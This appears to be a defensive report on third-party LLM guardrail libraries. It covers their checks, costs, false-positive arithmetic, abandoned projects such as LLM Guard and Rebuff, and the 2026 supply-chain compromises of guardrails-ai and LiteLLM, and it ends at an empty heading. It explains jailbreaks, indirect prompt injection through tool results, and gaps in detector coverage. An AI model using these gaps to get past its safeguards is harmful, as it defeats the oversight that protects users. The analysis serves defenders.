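# Trust and quality in third-party LLM guardrail libraries

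## What guardrail libraries do and how applications come to depend on them

A guardrail library is a software package that checks, blocks or alters what goes into or comes out of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers use these packages to moderate content and to keep personal data away from models that other companies run. They also use them to defend against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave. The wider term, guardrail product, also covers downloadable models and hosted services. The best-known libraries are free and install with one command, so a developer can add a safeguard without knowing much about how it works or how effective it is.

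### One request through an application

A customer might ask a shop's support assistant where a parcel is and include an e-mail address. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library, sits between such an application and its model. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the order in which the library runs its checks.

An input check first examines the message and can allow, alter or reject it. In this shop, the check also replaces the e-mail address with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original. If the check rejects the message, the customer gets a stock reply and the main model does not run. If the assistant needs the shop's delivery policy, a retrieval check can filter the passages before they enter the prompt. The application then calls the main model.

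If the model calls a tool to look up the parcel in a courier's database, an execution check validates the call's arguments and then its result, which may carry indirect prompt injection (the kind that arrives in a document or tool output). Last, an output check examines the draft reply and can edit or block it, for instance to redact another customer's address. Input and output checks are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, so an application that uses a guardrail library may not check what its tools return.

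A separate setting controls what happens after a failed check, and it is easy to overlook. In the library of the start-up Guardrails AI, a developer can have the application raise an error, repair the text or ask the model again. There is also a "noop" option, which Guardrails AI describes as logging the error and continuing. "Noop" is the default in Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025), a check that an outside contributor wrote. If a developer installs the check without changing that default, the application logs the failure but still sends the suspect prompt to the model.

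### Four kinds of check and what they cost

The cheapest check is a fixed rule, such as a list of banned words or a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches text of a certain form, such as an access key. Rules need no model and carry no fee per call. The maker of guardflow, a small package for the Rust programming language, measured about 27 nanoseconds to run one rule and 1.2 microseconds to run five. But a rule catches only what somebody specified beforehand. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on security logs with a rule-based filter in front of NeMo Guardrails. The filter caught all 50 of the disguised attacks it targeted and flagged none of 1,000 harmless log lines. The same team wrote both the disguises and the rules that undo them, so the perfect score is not very surprising.

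A small classifier is a model that only scores texts. It often has tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* documents one such classifier, part of the library LLM Guard. Its average time per text ranged from about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor, with the model in an optimised format, to 421 milliseconds on an ordinary cloud machine without that format. A listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, offers the same classifier as a hosted service for $0.08 an hour. Long texts need more than one scan because these models can process only a little text at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives a limit of 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel.

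An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared judges with specialised guardrail models and found the specialised ones about five times faster on content moderation, comparing medians, but not always cheaper. Qwen3Guard, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, took 0.19 seconds per prompt and cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts when run on one prompt at a time. The general model gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds and cost about 6 cents. Running Qwen3Guard on batches of prompts cut its cost to 0.4 cents. At the expensive end, GPT-5.2 cost 95 cents per 1,000 model responses checked.

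The delay grows when an application uses more than one judge. NeMo Guardrails' self-checks call a language model once for the input and again for the output, so a request that passes needs three calls in a row instead of one. On a single Apple computer running a 14-billion-parameter model, Koutidis and colleagues saw the median time rise from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Faster hardware would shrink both figures, and the call without guardrails was an unusually short yes-or-no classification, so the ratio should not be carried over to other applications. The team also tried having a smaller model screen requests and send only suspicious ones to the full set of checks. That cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell from 94.5% to 58.0%.

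Some guardrail models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them slower still. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports about 10 seconds per verdict for one such model, against 68 milliseconds for a model that outputs only a label. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a reasoning model and a label-only model on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve moderation accuracy. Na adds that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

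Redaction relies on entity recognition, which finds text that names a person, place, account or similar entity. Microsoft's *Presidio* combines several methods for this. For a payment card, a regular expression can find a run of digits of the right length, a checksum can rule out numbers that no bank would issue, and a nearby word such as "card" can raise the confidence score. Names have no fixed shape, so they need a trained model. A pattern-based recogniser takes about as much computation as any other fixed rule, while a model-based one takes about as much as a small classifier. Microsoft warns that Presidio may not find all sensitive information and tells users to add other protections.

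### The main packages and their makers

NeMo Guardrails mostly coordinates checks. It runs them in order and can use other models, outside services or a developer's own code for the detection.

Guardrails AI publishes a library of the same name and a public catalogue of checks, which it calls validators. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 varied validators. One detects jailbreaks, another passes a text if it is exactly two words long, and a third, presumably left over from a demonstration, looks for negative statements about a company called Sky Electric. Outsiders can submit validators through a command-line tool or, for more complex ones, a Google Form, according to Guardrails AI's *Validators*.

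The security start-up Protect AI released LLM Guard and Rebuff, and has since stopped maintaining both. LLM Guard is a collection of scanners that check inputs and outputs for personal data, secrets, toxicity, banned topics, prompt injection and other problems. Rebuff deals only with prompt injection, using four layers: rules, an LLM judge, a store of earlier attacks to compare with new prompts, and canary tokens. A canary token is a marker word planted in the prompt. If it appears in the output, the model has leaked its instructions.

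Microsoft's Presidio redacts text and images. Meta provides models that developers download. Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that detect jailbreaks and prompt injection. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends the smaller one for English-only applications with limited computing power, although it prevents slightly fewer attacks. Llama Guard is a larger model that checks text against a list of policies and identifies any that the text violates.

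A model developer, a chip company, a cloud company and a couple of start-ups made the best-known products. Individuals have also published many less popular packages. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "llm-guardrails" keyword* lists last-layer, for example, with one maintainer and 365 downloads in a month.

### Registries, dependencies and pinned versions

Developers get most of these packages from a package registry, a public store of installable software. PyPI is the registry for the programming language Python. When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* lists eight required dependencies for LlamaFirewall, another guardrail library, including one for downloading models and one for calling OpenAI's services. Those packages have dependencies of their own.

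Guardrails also depend on other guardrails. Guardrails AI distributes its validators as separate packages, and its projects on PyPI include one that detects personal data with Presidio and one that detects prompt injection with Rebuff. According to AppSec Santa, Rebuff was archived on 16 May 2025. A developer who uses the Rebuff validator relies on an abandoned prototype, possibly without having heard of it.

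Tutorials and platforms also lead developers to use guardrail libraries. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language-model applications, instructs readers of its security guide to install LLM Guard. The documentation of LangChain, a framework for building such applications, still listed Rebuff as an integration in May 2026. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* presents the NVIDIA library as a service within a larger commercial platform. The person responsible for an application may have decided nothing about its guardrail except to follow the instructions.

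Download counts give a rough idea of how widely these libraries are used. pepy.tech recorded 479,164 downloads of *nemoguardrails* in 30 days as of December 2026. It recorded 266,751 downloads of *llm-guard* in 30 days as of June 2026, more than a year after that library's last release. Both figures include automated builds, which can install the same package many times a day, so the number of people or applications using each library is unknown and surely far smaller.

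A developer can let the installer take the newest version of a library or can pin one, which means naming the exact version to install. Pinning keeps an application from changing unexpectedly and keeps out a compromised new release, but it also keeps out fixes. Pinning is probably why version 0.11.0 of NeMo Guardrails still had 27,500 downloads in the quarter when NVIDIA released 0.25.0. A pinned version can also become unavailable. According to StableBuild, one version of the guardrails-ai package disappeared from PyPI around 12 May 2026, so installs pinned to it now fail.

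### Code, weights and claims

A developer who adopts a guardrail takes three things on trust, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The code is the easiest part to inspect, but the PyPI registry does not inspect it. Rebuff's PyPI page carries the standard notice that PyPI is "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". The page gives a checksum for each file, which lets a developer confirm that the download matches what the maker uploaded. It shows no provenance, meaning a verifiable record of how the file was built or published. Developers therefore cannot check that the download matches the public source code.

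The model weights are the parameters of a trained detector, and they are often stored separately from the library's code. Protect AI keeps the models for LLM Guard on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. Guardrails AI lets developers choose whether a validator's models download along with its code or run remotely. Developers have to test a detector to find out which texts it will flag, because the code does not show this. Pinning the package version does not pin the weights unless the code specifies an exact revision of the model.

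Protect AI advertises "unmatched reliability" for LLM Guard in *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy*, but writes "We are still testing it" in its technical documentation for the prompt-injection classifier. The library's licence, reproduced on pepy.tech, disclaims any warranty that the software is fit for a purpose. This wording is standard for free software, but it leaves the risk with developers who use the library.

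NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* is more useful because it gives numbers. NVIDIA attacked a sample chatbot with Garak, an open-source scanner, first without protection and then with increasing protection. Against attempts to generate malicious software, the protection rate rose from 50.2% to 100%. Against one set of jailbreaks, it rose from 27.3% to 61.3% after NVIDIA added instructions and dialogue checks, then fell to 52.7% after it added input and output checks. NVIDIA acknowledges that it did not test whether the guardrails block legitimate requests, which is a large gap because a guardrail that refused everything would have scored 100% on every test.

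Scores from different makers are hard to compare. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail gives developers one interface to many guardrails. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share the same data, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. The page also shows how the library marks training overlap, which occurs when a detector's training data includes test material. Its example is a prompt-injection detector scored on a dataset that its maker had trained it on.

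### Detection rates, false alarms and rare attacks

Judging a detector requires at least two numbers. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

A detector flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Developers using Qwen3Guard in effect set the threshold by choosing whether to count its middle label, "controversial", as harmful. Waibl and colleagues found that, with the same weights, the 8-billion-parameter version detected 94.9% of harmful prompts when "controversial" counted as harmful and 82.3% when it did not.

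How many alarms are real also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an application receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 attacks and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, which is 999. Of 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

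share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. Raising the detection rate in the example to 100% would lift that share only to about 9%, whereas cutting *f* to 0.1% would lift it to about 47%.

This is why a single accuracy figure is so uninformative. The AWS listing gives an accuracy of about 95% for Protect AI's classifier, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the traffic above. If the 95% figure means that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, it would raise 4,995 false alarms on the same traffic.

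Small tests leave the false-positive rate uncertain, even when they find no false positives. In the input-moderation test by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged none of 300 harmless prompts, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends to 1.3%. At that rate, the 99,900 harmless inputs in the example would cause about 1,300 false alarms.

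## Repository records: which libraries are still maintained

A detection rate describes one version of a detector at the time of one test. Whether the detector's misses get fixed afterwards depends on the library's maintainers. Most of these projects keep their code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, where anyone can look up when work stopped. Developers save each change as a commit, and the maker occasionally gathers commits into a numbered release and uploads it to a package registry. Developers who install from PyPI, one such registry, get nothing new until then. An owner who gives up on a project can archive its repository. The code stays visible and the package still installs, but the repository becomes read-only and accepts no more fixes or bug reports.

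### LLM Guard

LLM Guard has had three owners. A start-up called Laiyer AI wrote it. In January 2024, Protect AI (2024) announced that it had bought Laiyer AI and would sell a commercial version with more features than the free one. Version 0.3.15 of the free library came out on 22 August 2024, according to the security company Snyk, and version 0.3.16 followed nine months later, on 19 May 2025. There has been no release since.

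On 22 July 2025, Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI. The company announced that Protect AI's technology would go into Prisma AIRS, its commercial platform for AI security, and did not mention LLM Guard (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Ecosyste.ms, which collects repository metadata, lists a change to the LLM Guard repository on 13 October 2025, but nothing added after May reached developers who install from PyPI.

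Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the LLM Guard repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product, and so has a reason to make the news sound urgent. But the tool directory AppSec Santa also lists the repository as archived. According to the directory, Protect AI has said that it no longer maintains the project's models on Hugging Face either. This is probably the greater loss, because the scanners for prompt injection, toxicity and personal data all rely on those models.

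Ben links the archiving to a shift in priorities after the purchase. The dates only partly support this, because the nine-month gap between releases came before the purchase closed. From early 2024, Protect AI also had a paid product that it could favour over the free one.

LLM Guard's repository was archived almost fourteen months after the last release, and in between, developers had no formal sign that the project was finished. In the PyPI description for that release, Protect AI wrote that it was "constantly improving and updating the repository".

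### Rebuff

A notice at the top of Rebuff's documentation called it "still a prototype", and four of the eight items on its roadmap were still open when work stopped, including a mode that would run without outside services. The project began in April 2023 under an individual's GitHub account, and Protect AI took it over that July, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). Twelve people contributed code, but one of them made 165 of the 314 commits, judging by figures from Ecosyste.ms.

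Protect AI published the last release of Rebuff, version 0.1.1, in January 2024. The last recorded change to the repository came on 7 August 2024, and Protect AI archived it on 16 May 2025. Cankurt writes in *Rebuff* that Protect AI had moved its work on prompt injection into LLM Guard. LLM Guard had its last release three days after Protect AI archived Rebuff, so developers who switched to it in May 2025 got no new releases after that month.

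Developers could still find Rebuff on several sites after the project ended. In December 2026 its PyPI page still had the installation command and the prototype warning, but no notice that the project had ended. The LangChain documentation from May 2026 has no such notice either. Its instructions are to install Rebuff, with no version specified, and to get a key from Rebuff's hosted demonstration site. Its sample code also differs from the code in Rebuff's own instructions, which suggests that nobody has revised the page in a long time. Good First Issue, a directory for people looking for a first project to contribute to, still listed *protectai/rebuff* in December 2025, seven months after the repository stopped accepting contributions.

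### Unofficial copies

LLM Guard's licence lets anyone copy, change and republish the code. *LLM Guard Rails* on PyPI is a fork, meaning a copy that somebody else develops separately. It installs as "llm-guardrails-maintained", and its code is in what appears to be an individual's GitHub account.

The fork's maintainer lists two security fixes in packages that LLM Guard depends on, three bug fixes, support for newer versions of Python and an extra rule-based scanner, but no retrained detector. One of the security fixes requires version 2.2.362 of Presidio's anonymising package. That version appeared on 15 March 2026, according to piwheels' *presidio-anonymizer*, so someone was still working on the fork about ten months after the original's last release.

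Adopting the fork means trusting a stranger with a sensitive part of the application. A guardrail library reads every text that an application passes to it, including the personal data it is supposed to remove. Anyone who can publish a new version could therefore collect that data or turn the checks off. Nothing suggests that this maintainer intends to do either, but users have little information for judging that.

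PyPI's Trusted Publishing system lets an identified automated process upload each release, so no person needs to hold a long-lived upload key. The fork does not use it. Neither did LLM Guard, but its users at least knew which company had uploaded the package and could hold that company responsible. Presidio does use it, and PyPI's *Presidio Analyzer package* shows provenance that ties the file to Microsoft's repository.

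The security company Akto has also republished LLM Guard, as "akto-llm-guard". Its first release on PyPI is numbered 0.3.16, the same as Protect AI's last release, and PyPI also lists a version 0.3.17. The unofficial fork is at 0.3.18. A developer searching PyPI could mistake these for three successive releases of one library, but they come from three publishers who may not have looked at each other's changes.

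A company can also keep a private fork. Ben recommends this only to teams that must run security software from source code they control and have the staff to patch it indefinitely. Without that staff, he writes, a fork is no better than the archived repository and takes more work.

### A census of nine libraries

The table below covers the guardrail libraries from the background section for which a public record gives a dated release or a current version in 2026, plus three smaller ones (Vigil, ZenGuard and HeimdaLLM). It leaves out LlamaFirewall because PyPI Stats lists its version number but no date. This is a convenience sample, so its proportions can't be generalised to all guardrail packages. Choosing well-known libraries favours those that have survived, while two of the three smaller ones come from a list with many older tools.

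Vigil is a scanner for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Its creator, Adam Swanda, told Help Net Security in *Vigil* that it was more a demonstration of what is possible than something to use directly in production, though he planned to continue developing it in the near term. The last release came on 31 December 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *deadbits/vigil-llm*, and the last code change a month later. In spring 2025 Ecosyste.ms still listed the repository as not archived, so visitors could tell that work had stopped only from the old dates.

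The date for HeimdaLLM, which restricts what a model can output, comes from sekaigate's *LLM*, a list of defensive tools. The list names Check Point as the owner of the guardrail company Lakera, so it was updated after September 2025. The version number for Guardrails AI's library comes from depscope, a site that tracks packages.

| Library | Owner | Last release | Last code change | Status | Source |
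|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | 0.25.0, 19 November 2026 | – | active | pepy.tech |
| Presidio | Microsoft | 2.2.364, 22 July 2026 | – | active | piwheels |
| Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | 0.10.0, current in May 2026 | – | probably active | depscope |
| LLM Guard | Laiyer AI, then Protect AI, now Palo Alto Networks | 0.3.16, 19 May 2025 | 13 October 2025, apart from any closing notice | archived 9 July 2026 | pepy.tech, Ecosyste.ms, Ben |
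| ZenGuard | two maintainers | 0.3.0, about February 2025 | – | unknown after April 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
| last-layer | one maintainer | 0.1.33, about April 2024 | – | no release in the year to April 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
| Rebuff | an individual, then Protect AI, now Palo Alto Networks | 0.1.1, January 2024 | 7 August 2024 | archived 16 May 2025 | Cankurt, Ecosyste.ms |
| Vigil | Adam Swanda | 0.10.3-alpha, 31 December 2023 | 31 January 2024 | inactive, not archived in spring 2025 | RepositoryStats, Ecosyste.ms |
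| HeimdaLLM | – | – | 16 July 2024 | inactive | sekaigate |

*A dash means that the source gives no value.*

Two of the nine libraries are archived, and three more appear to have stopped activity in 2024 without being formally discontinued, based on their latest records. Checking only for GitHub's archive label would therefore miss three of the five inactive libraries. Rebuff and LLM Guard were each labeled as archived only after about nine months without a recorded code change or release.

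The two libraries with the clearest signs of upkeep belong to NVIDIA and Microsoft. A large owner does not guarantee maintenance, however, since Palo Alto Networks is also large and now owns both of the archived libraries. It may matter more whether the owner uses the library in something it sells. Red Hat, for example, offers NeMo Guardrails within a commercial platform, which gives NVIDIA at least one strong business reason to keep it working.

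Hosted guardrails also change owners. Check Point bought Lakera, which sells a hosted detector called Lakera Guard, in September 2025, according to Cankurt. A new owner can keep retraining a hosted detector without customers having to install anything, but it can also switch the service off, whereas an abandoned library keeps running. Ben gives the example of Humanloop, a hosted tool for developers of language-model applications, which closed after its team joined Anthropic.

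### How a frozen detector ages

A detector can get worse without any visible sign. When an attack is unlike anything in its training data, the detector gives the text a low score and the application continues as usual. By contrast, a package that converts dates or resizes images can go years without a new release and still work. If a change elsewhere breaks it, the application usually crashes or gives a visibly wrong result.

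Guardrail libraries age partly in the same ways as other software. If someone finds a security flaw in LLM Guard or in a package it depends on, no official fix will come. Ben points out that LLM Guard requires particular versions of the packages that run its models, so a team may have to delay upgrading its other software to keep the guardrail working. According to AppSec Santa, LLM Guard already lacks support for Python 3.13 and later, and works only with 3.10 to 3.12.

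LLM Guard's prompt-injection classifier dates from 2024. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes its training data as 22 public datasets plus examples the company wrote from research papers, security competitions and user feedback. The classifier handles only English and does not detect jailbreaks. The 2024 accuracy measurement cannot cover attacks invented since then. Because the project is closed, users also have no maintainer to report missed attacks to, which removes one source of training data.

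Ben argues that a detector "frozen in time decays against an adversary that doesn't". This is plausible, but Ben does not measure how fast detectors decay. A good way to measure this would be to run one unchanged detector on attacks from successive years and check its false-positive rate on ordinary texts, since the way people write to chatbots changes too.

Some checks stay correct without updates, provided that their code still runs. LLM Guard, for example, includes scanners that test whether an output is valid JSON (a common data format), count the tokens in a prompt or look for words from a list that the developer supplies. If a package contains only such checks, a long period without commits may just mean that the work is finished, so old commit dates alone are not a good reason to reject it.

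Even a rule-based check can go out of date if the thing it looks for changes. JSON doesn't change and card numbers rarely do, but attacks change whenever somebody thinks of a new one. Access keys change too. LLM Guard's secrets scanner recognises them by their formats, and companies often introduce new formats, so a scanner that is no longer updated may let those keys through however well it was written.

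According to Ben, most teams that use LLM Guard run only some of four scanners: personal data, secrets, prompt injection and toxicity. Nobody will retrain the models that three of these scanners depend on, or extend the list of key formats that the secrets scanner uses. If Ben is right, the checks that will keep working well without maintenance are mostly ones that few people use.

The Rebuff project has ended, but one of its layers can still improve, because the store of earlier attacks belongs to the developer who runs Rebuff and can keep growing. Another layer is an LLM judge that calls OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by default. That model is now old, and the default will stop working if OpenAI withdraws it. The developer can choose a newer model, but nobody at the project will test whether the old prompt works well with it.

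### What stars, downloads and commit dates measure

GitHub users can star a repository, much as they would bookmark a page. LLM Guard had 1,665 stars in May 2025, the month of its last release, according to Ecosyste.ms. By October 2026, three months after it was archived, it had about 3,200. Rebuff had 1,270 stars shortly before it was archived and 1,389 that December. People seldom remove their stars, so the total mostly reflects how many people have ever been interested. A developer who chooses between two libraries by star count could easily pick one that is no longer maintained.

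Download counts are a closer measure of use, but they can mislead. The headline figure in Protect AI's 2024 announcement was more than 2.5 million downloads of LLM Guard a month. Further down, the company explains that this counted downloads of its models from Hugging Face. The library itself had about 13,000. An application may download the models again each time it starts on a new machine, and other software can use them without the library, so neither number is a count of users.

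By June 2026 the library's own monthly download count was about 267,000, roughly 20 times the 2024 figure, although the two sources may count differently. According to pepy.tech, almost two-fifths of downloads in the latest quarter were of versions from August 2024 or earlier. Some of these are surely pinned installations. Others look automatic, because three old versions (0.3.7, 0.3.9 and 0.3.13) each had about 8,100 downloads, and people are unlikely to choose them in such equal numbers.

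Some automatic downloads come from mirrors, which are copies of the whole registry that organisations keep for themselves. According to PyPI Stats, a mirror fetches each new version of every package, which produces a burst of downloads on release days. Counts that include mirrors therefore make packages with frequent releases look more widely used than they are. Counts can also understate use. An application that installed LLM Guard once in 2025 and has run ever since adds nothing to this year's total, even if it checks a million prompts a day.

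Commit dates are the best of these signals for maintenance, but they show only that somebody changed something. Sekaigate dates Rebuff's last commit to 25 January 2024, while Ecosyste.ms dates it to 7 August, possibly because it counts work on a branch that was never merged. Automated labels based on commit dates have the same problems. The tracker behind beam's *protectai/llm-guard* labelled the library "dying" when its last commit was eight months old. By October 2026, beam labelled it "stable" because of a newer commit, quite possibly the one that announced the library's end.

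A recent date on a model can mislead in the same way. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a smaller, faster version of LLM Guard's classifier. HikmaAI says it did no retraining, so the 2026 model was last trained to detect attacks in 2024 or earlier.

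## Security advisories: when the guardrail package is itself the weakness

An unmaintained library gets no security fixes, but an actively maintained one can suffer a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker takes over the release process and sends malicious code to everyone who installs the next version. In 2026 this happened once to Guardrails AI's library and twice to LiteLLM, a gateway through which many applications call both models and guardrails.

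Most of the public evidence comes from security advisories, notices that describe a flaw or an attack, the affected versions and what users should do. Many have a CVE number, which lets different databases refer to the same problem, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

### What a guardrail package can reach

A guardrail library runs inside the application, so besides the texts it checks, it can usually read whatever else the application can, such as database passwords and keys for paid model services. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* lists API keys, cloud credentials and development secrets as what makes Guardrails AI's library worth attacking. The malware collected credentials in all three attacks of 2026.

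LiteLLM is a gateway that gives developers one interface to over a hundred models, and organisations increasingly use it to store their keys to several providers in one place. A single compromised machine then exposes more credentials than a typical application would, as the security company Snyk points out in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

Secrets can also leak without an attacker. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug in how it logged guardrail results. If a developer's custom guardrail returned the full request data, LiteLLM could copy the request's headers into its logs, including API keys in plain text. Administrators who could see spending records could read the keys, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system. Requests still went through as normal, so users had little reason to notice the leak.

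### Guardrails AI, 11 May 2026

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published version 0.10.1 of the guardrails-ai package to PyPI. Gurucul compared it with version 0.10.0 and found that the only change was about 15 lines added to one file. When an application on a Linux machine loaded the package, those lines downloaded and ran a second program. Guardrails AI's advisory is listed in OSV's public vulnerability database as *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026).

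That program steals credentials and tries to spread to every package the victim can publish, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), which attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. The same campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and of Mistral AI's Python package.

Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) supports this timing, since SafeDep added guardrails-ai to its list at about 03:05 UTC, two hours after the upload. PyPI then quarantined the project, which marks it as potentially harmful and stops people from easily installing it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). The quarantine covered clean versions too, so Guardrails AI told users to install 0.10.0 from GitHub in the meantime.

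Guardrails AI also told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential the machine could access and check their GitHub accounts for unauthorised activity. The company cancelled all keys for its Hub two days after the attack. A clean version, 0.10.2, was available by 5 June, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

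The advisory defines affected users as those who installed the package "on May 11, 2026". But 6 p.m. Pacific time was already 1 a.m. on May 12 in UTC, so a developer in Europe or Asia who took the date literally could wrongly conclude they were safe. Checking the version number is better.

The maintainers said they had seen no requests from the malicious version to their infrastructure and no evidence of user data leaving through their systems. This does not rule out theft, because the malware contacted servers outside Guardrails AI's infrastructure, and the company's logs would not record data sent there from a user's machine.

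Guardrails AI's advisory does not give the number of affected users. According to depscope, the package had about 54,000 downloads a week in May 2026, or an average of roughly 650 every two hours. Some of those downloads would have been pinned to older versions.

The attack began with a stolen GitHub access token, which lets its holder act as a particular user. Gurucul, citing the project's security notice, reports that the token belonged to an employee. The attacker used it to start automated processes in several of the company's repositories. These processes exposed the secrets needed to publish releases, and the attacker used those secrets to upload version 0.10.1. Gurucul does not report how the token was stolen.

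### The database entry dated 19 May

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* has a separate entry for a second attack on the library, on 19 May, that is almost certainly an error. The entry describes a hijacked account on npm, the JavaScript registry, and an attack on charting packages. It advises users to delete a folder that Python projects do not normally have. The same text appears in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package*, so somebody probably attached a description of a different attack to both packages.

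The date also has a likely explanation. The attack happened on 11 May, but GitHub published its reviewed advisory on 19 May, which is also the date on GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), the correct entry for the attack. No other record of the incident lists any malicious version except 0.10.1.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) is yet another entry for the same event, so counting database entries would exaggerate the number of attacks. OSV's malicious-package entry came out less than five hours after the upload, and GitHub's reviewed advisory came out after a week. The CVE record appeared in NVD after more than three weeks, so a team whose scanner read only NVD would have learned of the attack in June.

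### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that attackers had compromised five days earlier. LiteLLM's automated build process ran Trivy without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two other causes: all steps of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need.

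The attackers used these credentials to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Snyk attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group that OSV links to the Guardrails AI compromise in May.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were discovered partly by luck. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a plugin that installed LiteLLM as a dependency when his computer ran out of memory, because a mistake in the malware made it keep starting new copies of itself. Without that mistake, the malicious versions might have stayed up for much longer. When users discussed the problem on GitHub, the attackers posted 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion.

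Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is the best figure because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the packages were available for longer than LiteLLM's 40 minutes. LiteLLM does not explain its figure. Snyk's figure is close to PyPI's but relies on an approximate quarantine time.

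A team checking old build records would miss almost three-quarters of the period if it looked only at the first 40 minutes. LiteLLM told users to check everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which is the safer approach.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, though this is not a count of victims. It estimated from LiteLLM's normal traffic that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and so took the latest version. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that credentials from more than 2,500 organisations may have been exposed.

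depscope lists LiteLLM among the 55 dependencies of Guardrails AI's library, so developers who installed that library on 24 March without pinning its dependencies to fixed versions may have received the malware without choosing LiteLLM themselves. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, were not affected because LiteLLM had pinned the dependencies inside it.

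### LiteLLM again, 21 October 2026

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build process, replaced long-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images. Seven months later, its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM).

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone at LiteLLM committed to a public repository in May. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents and found a token there that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker eventually had three GitHub tokens. In *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, Arghire (2026)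 reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it, so the approval step did not stop the attack.

The version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, based on the times in KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). The attack also reached the container images this time, including the one labelled "latest", and those stayed up almost an hour longer. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Removing a bad package quickly therefore does not help users who have already installed it unless they also replace their credentials quickly.

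### Ordinary flaws

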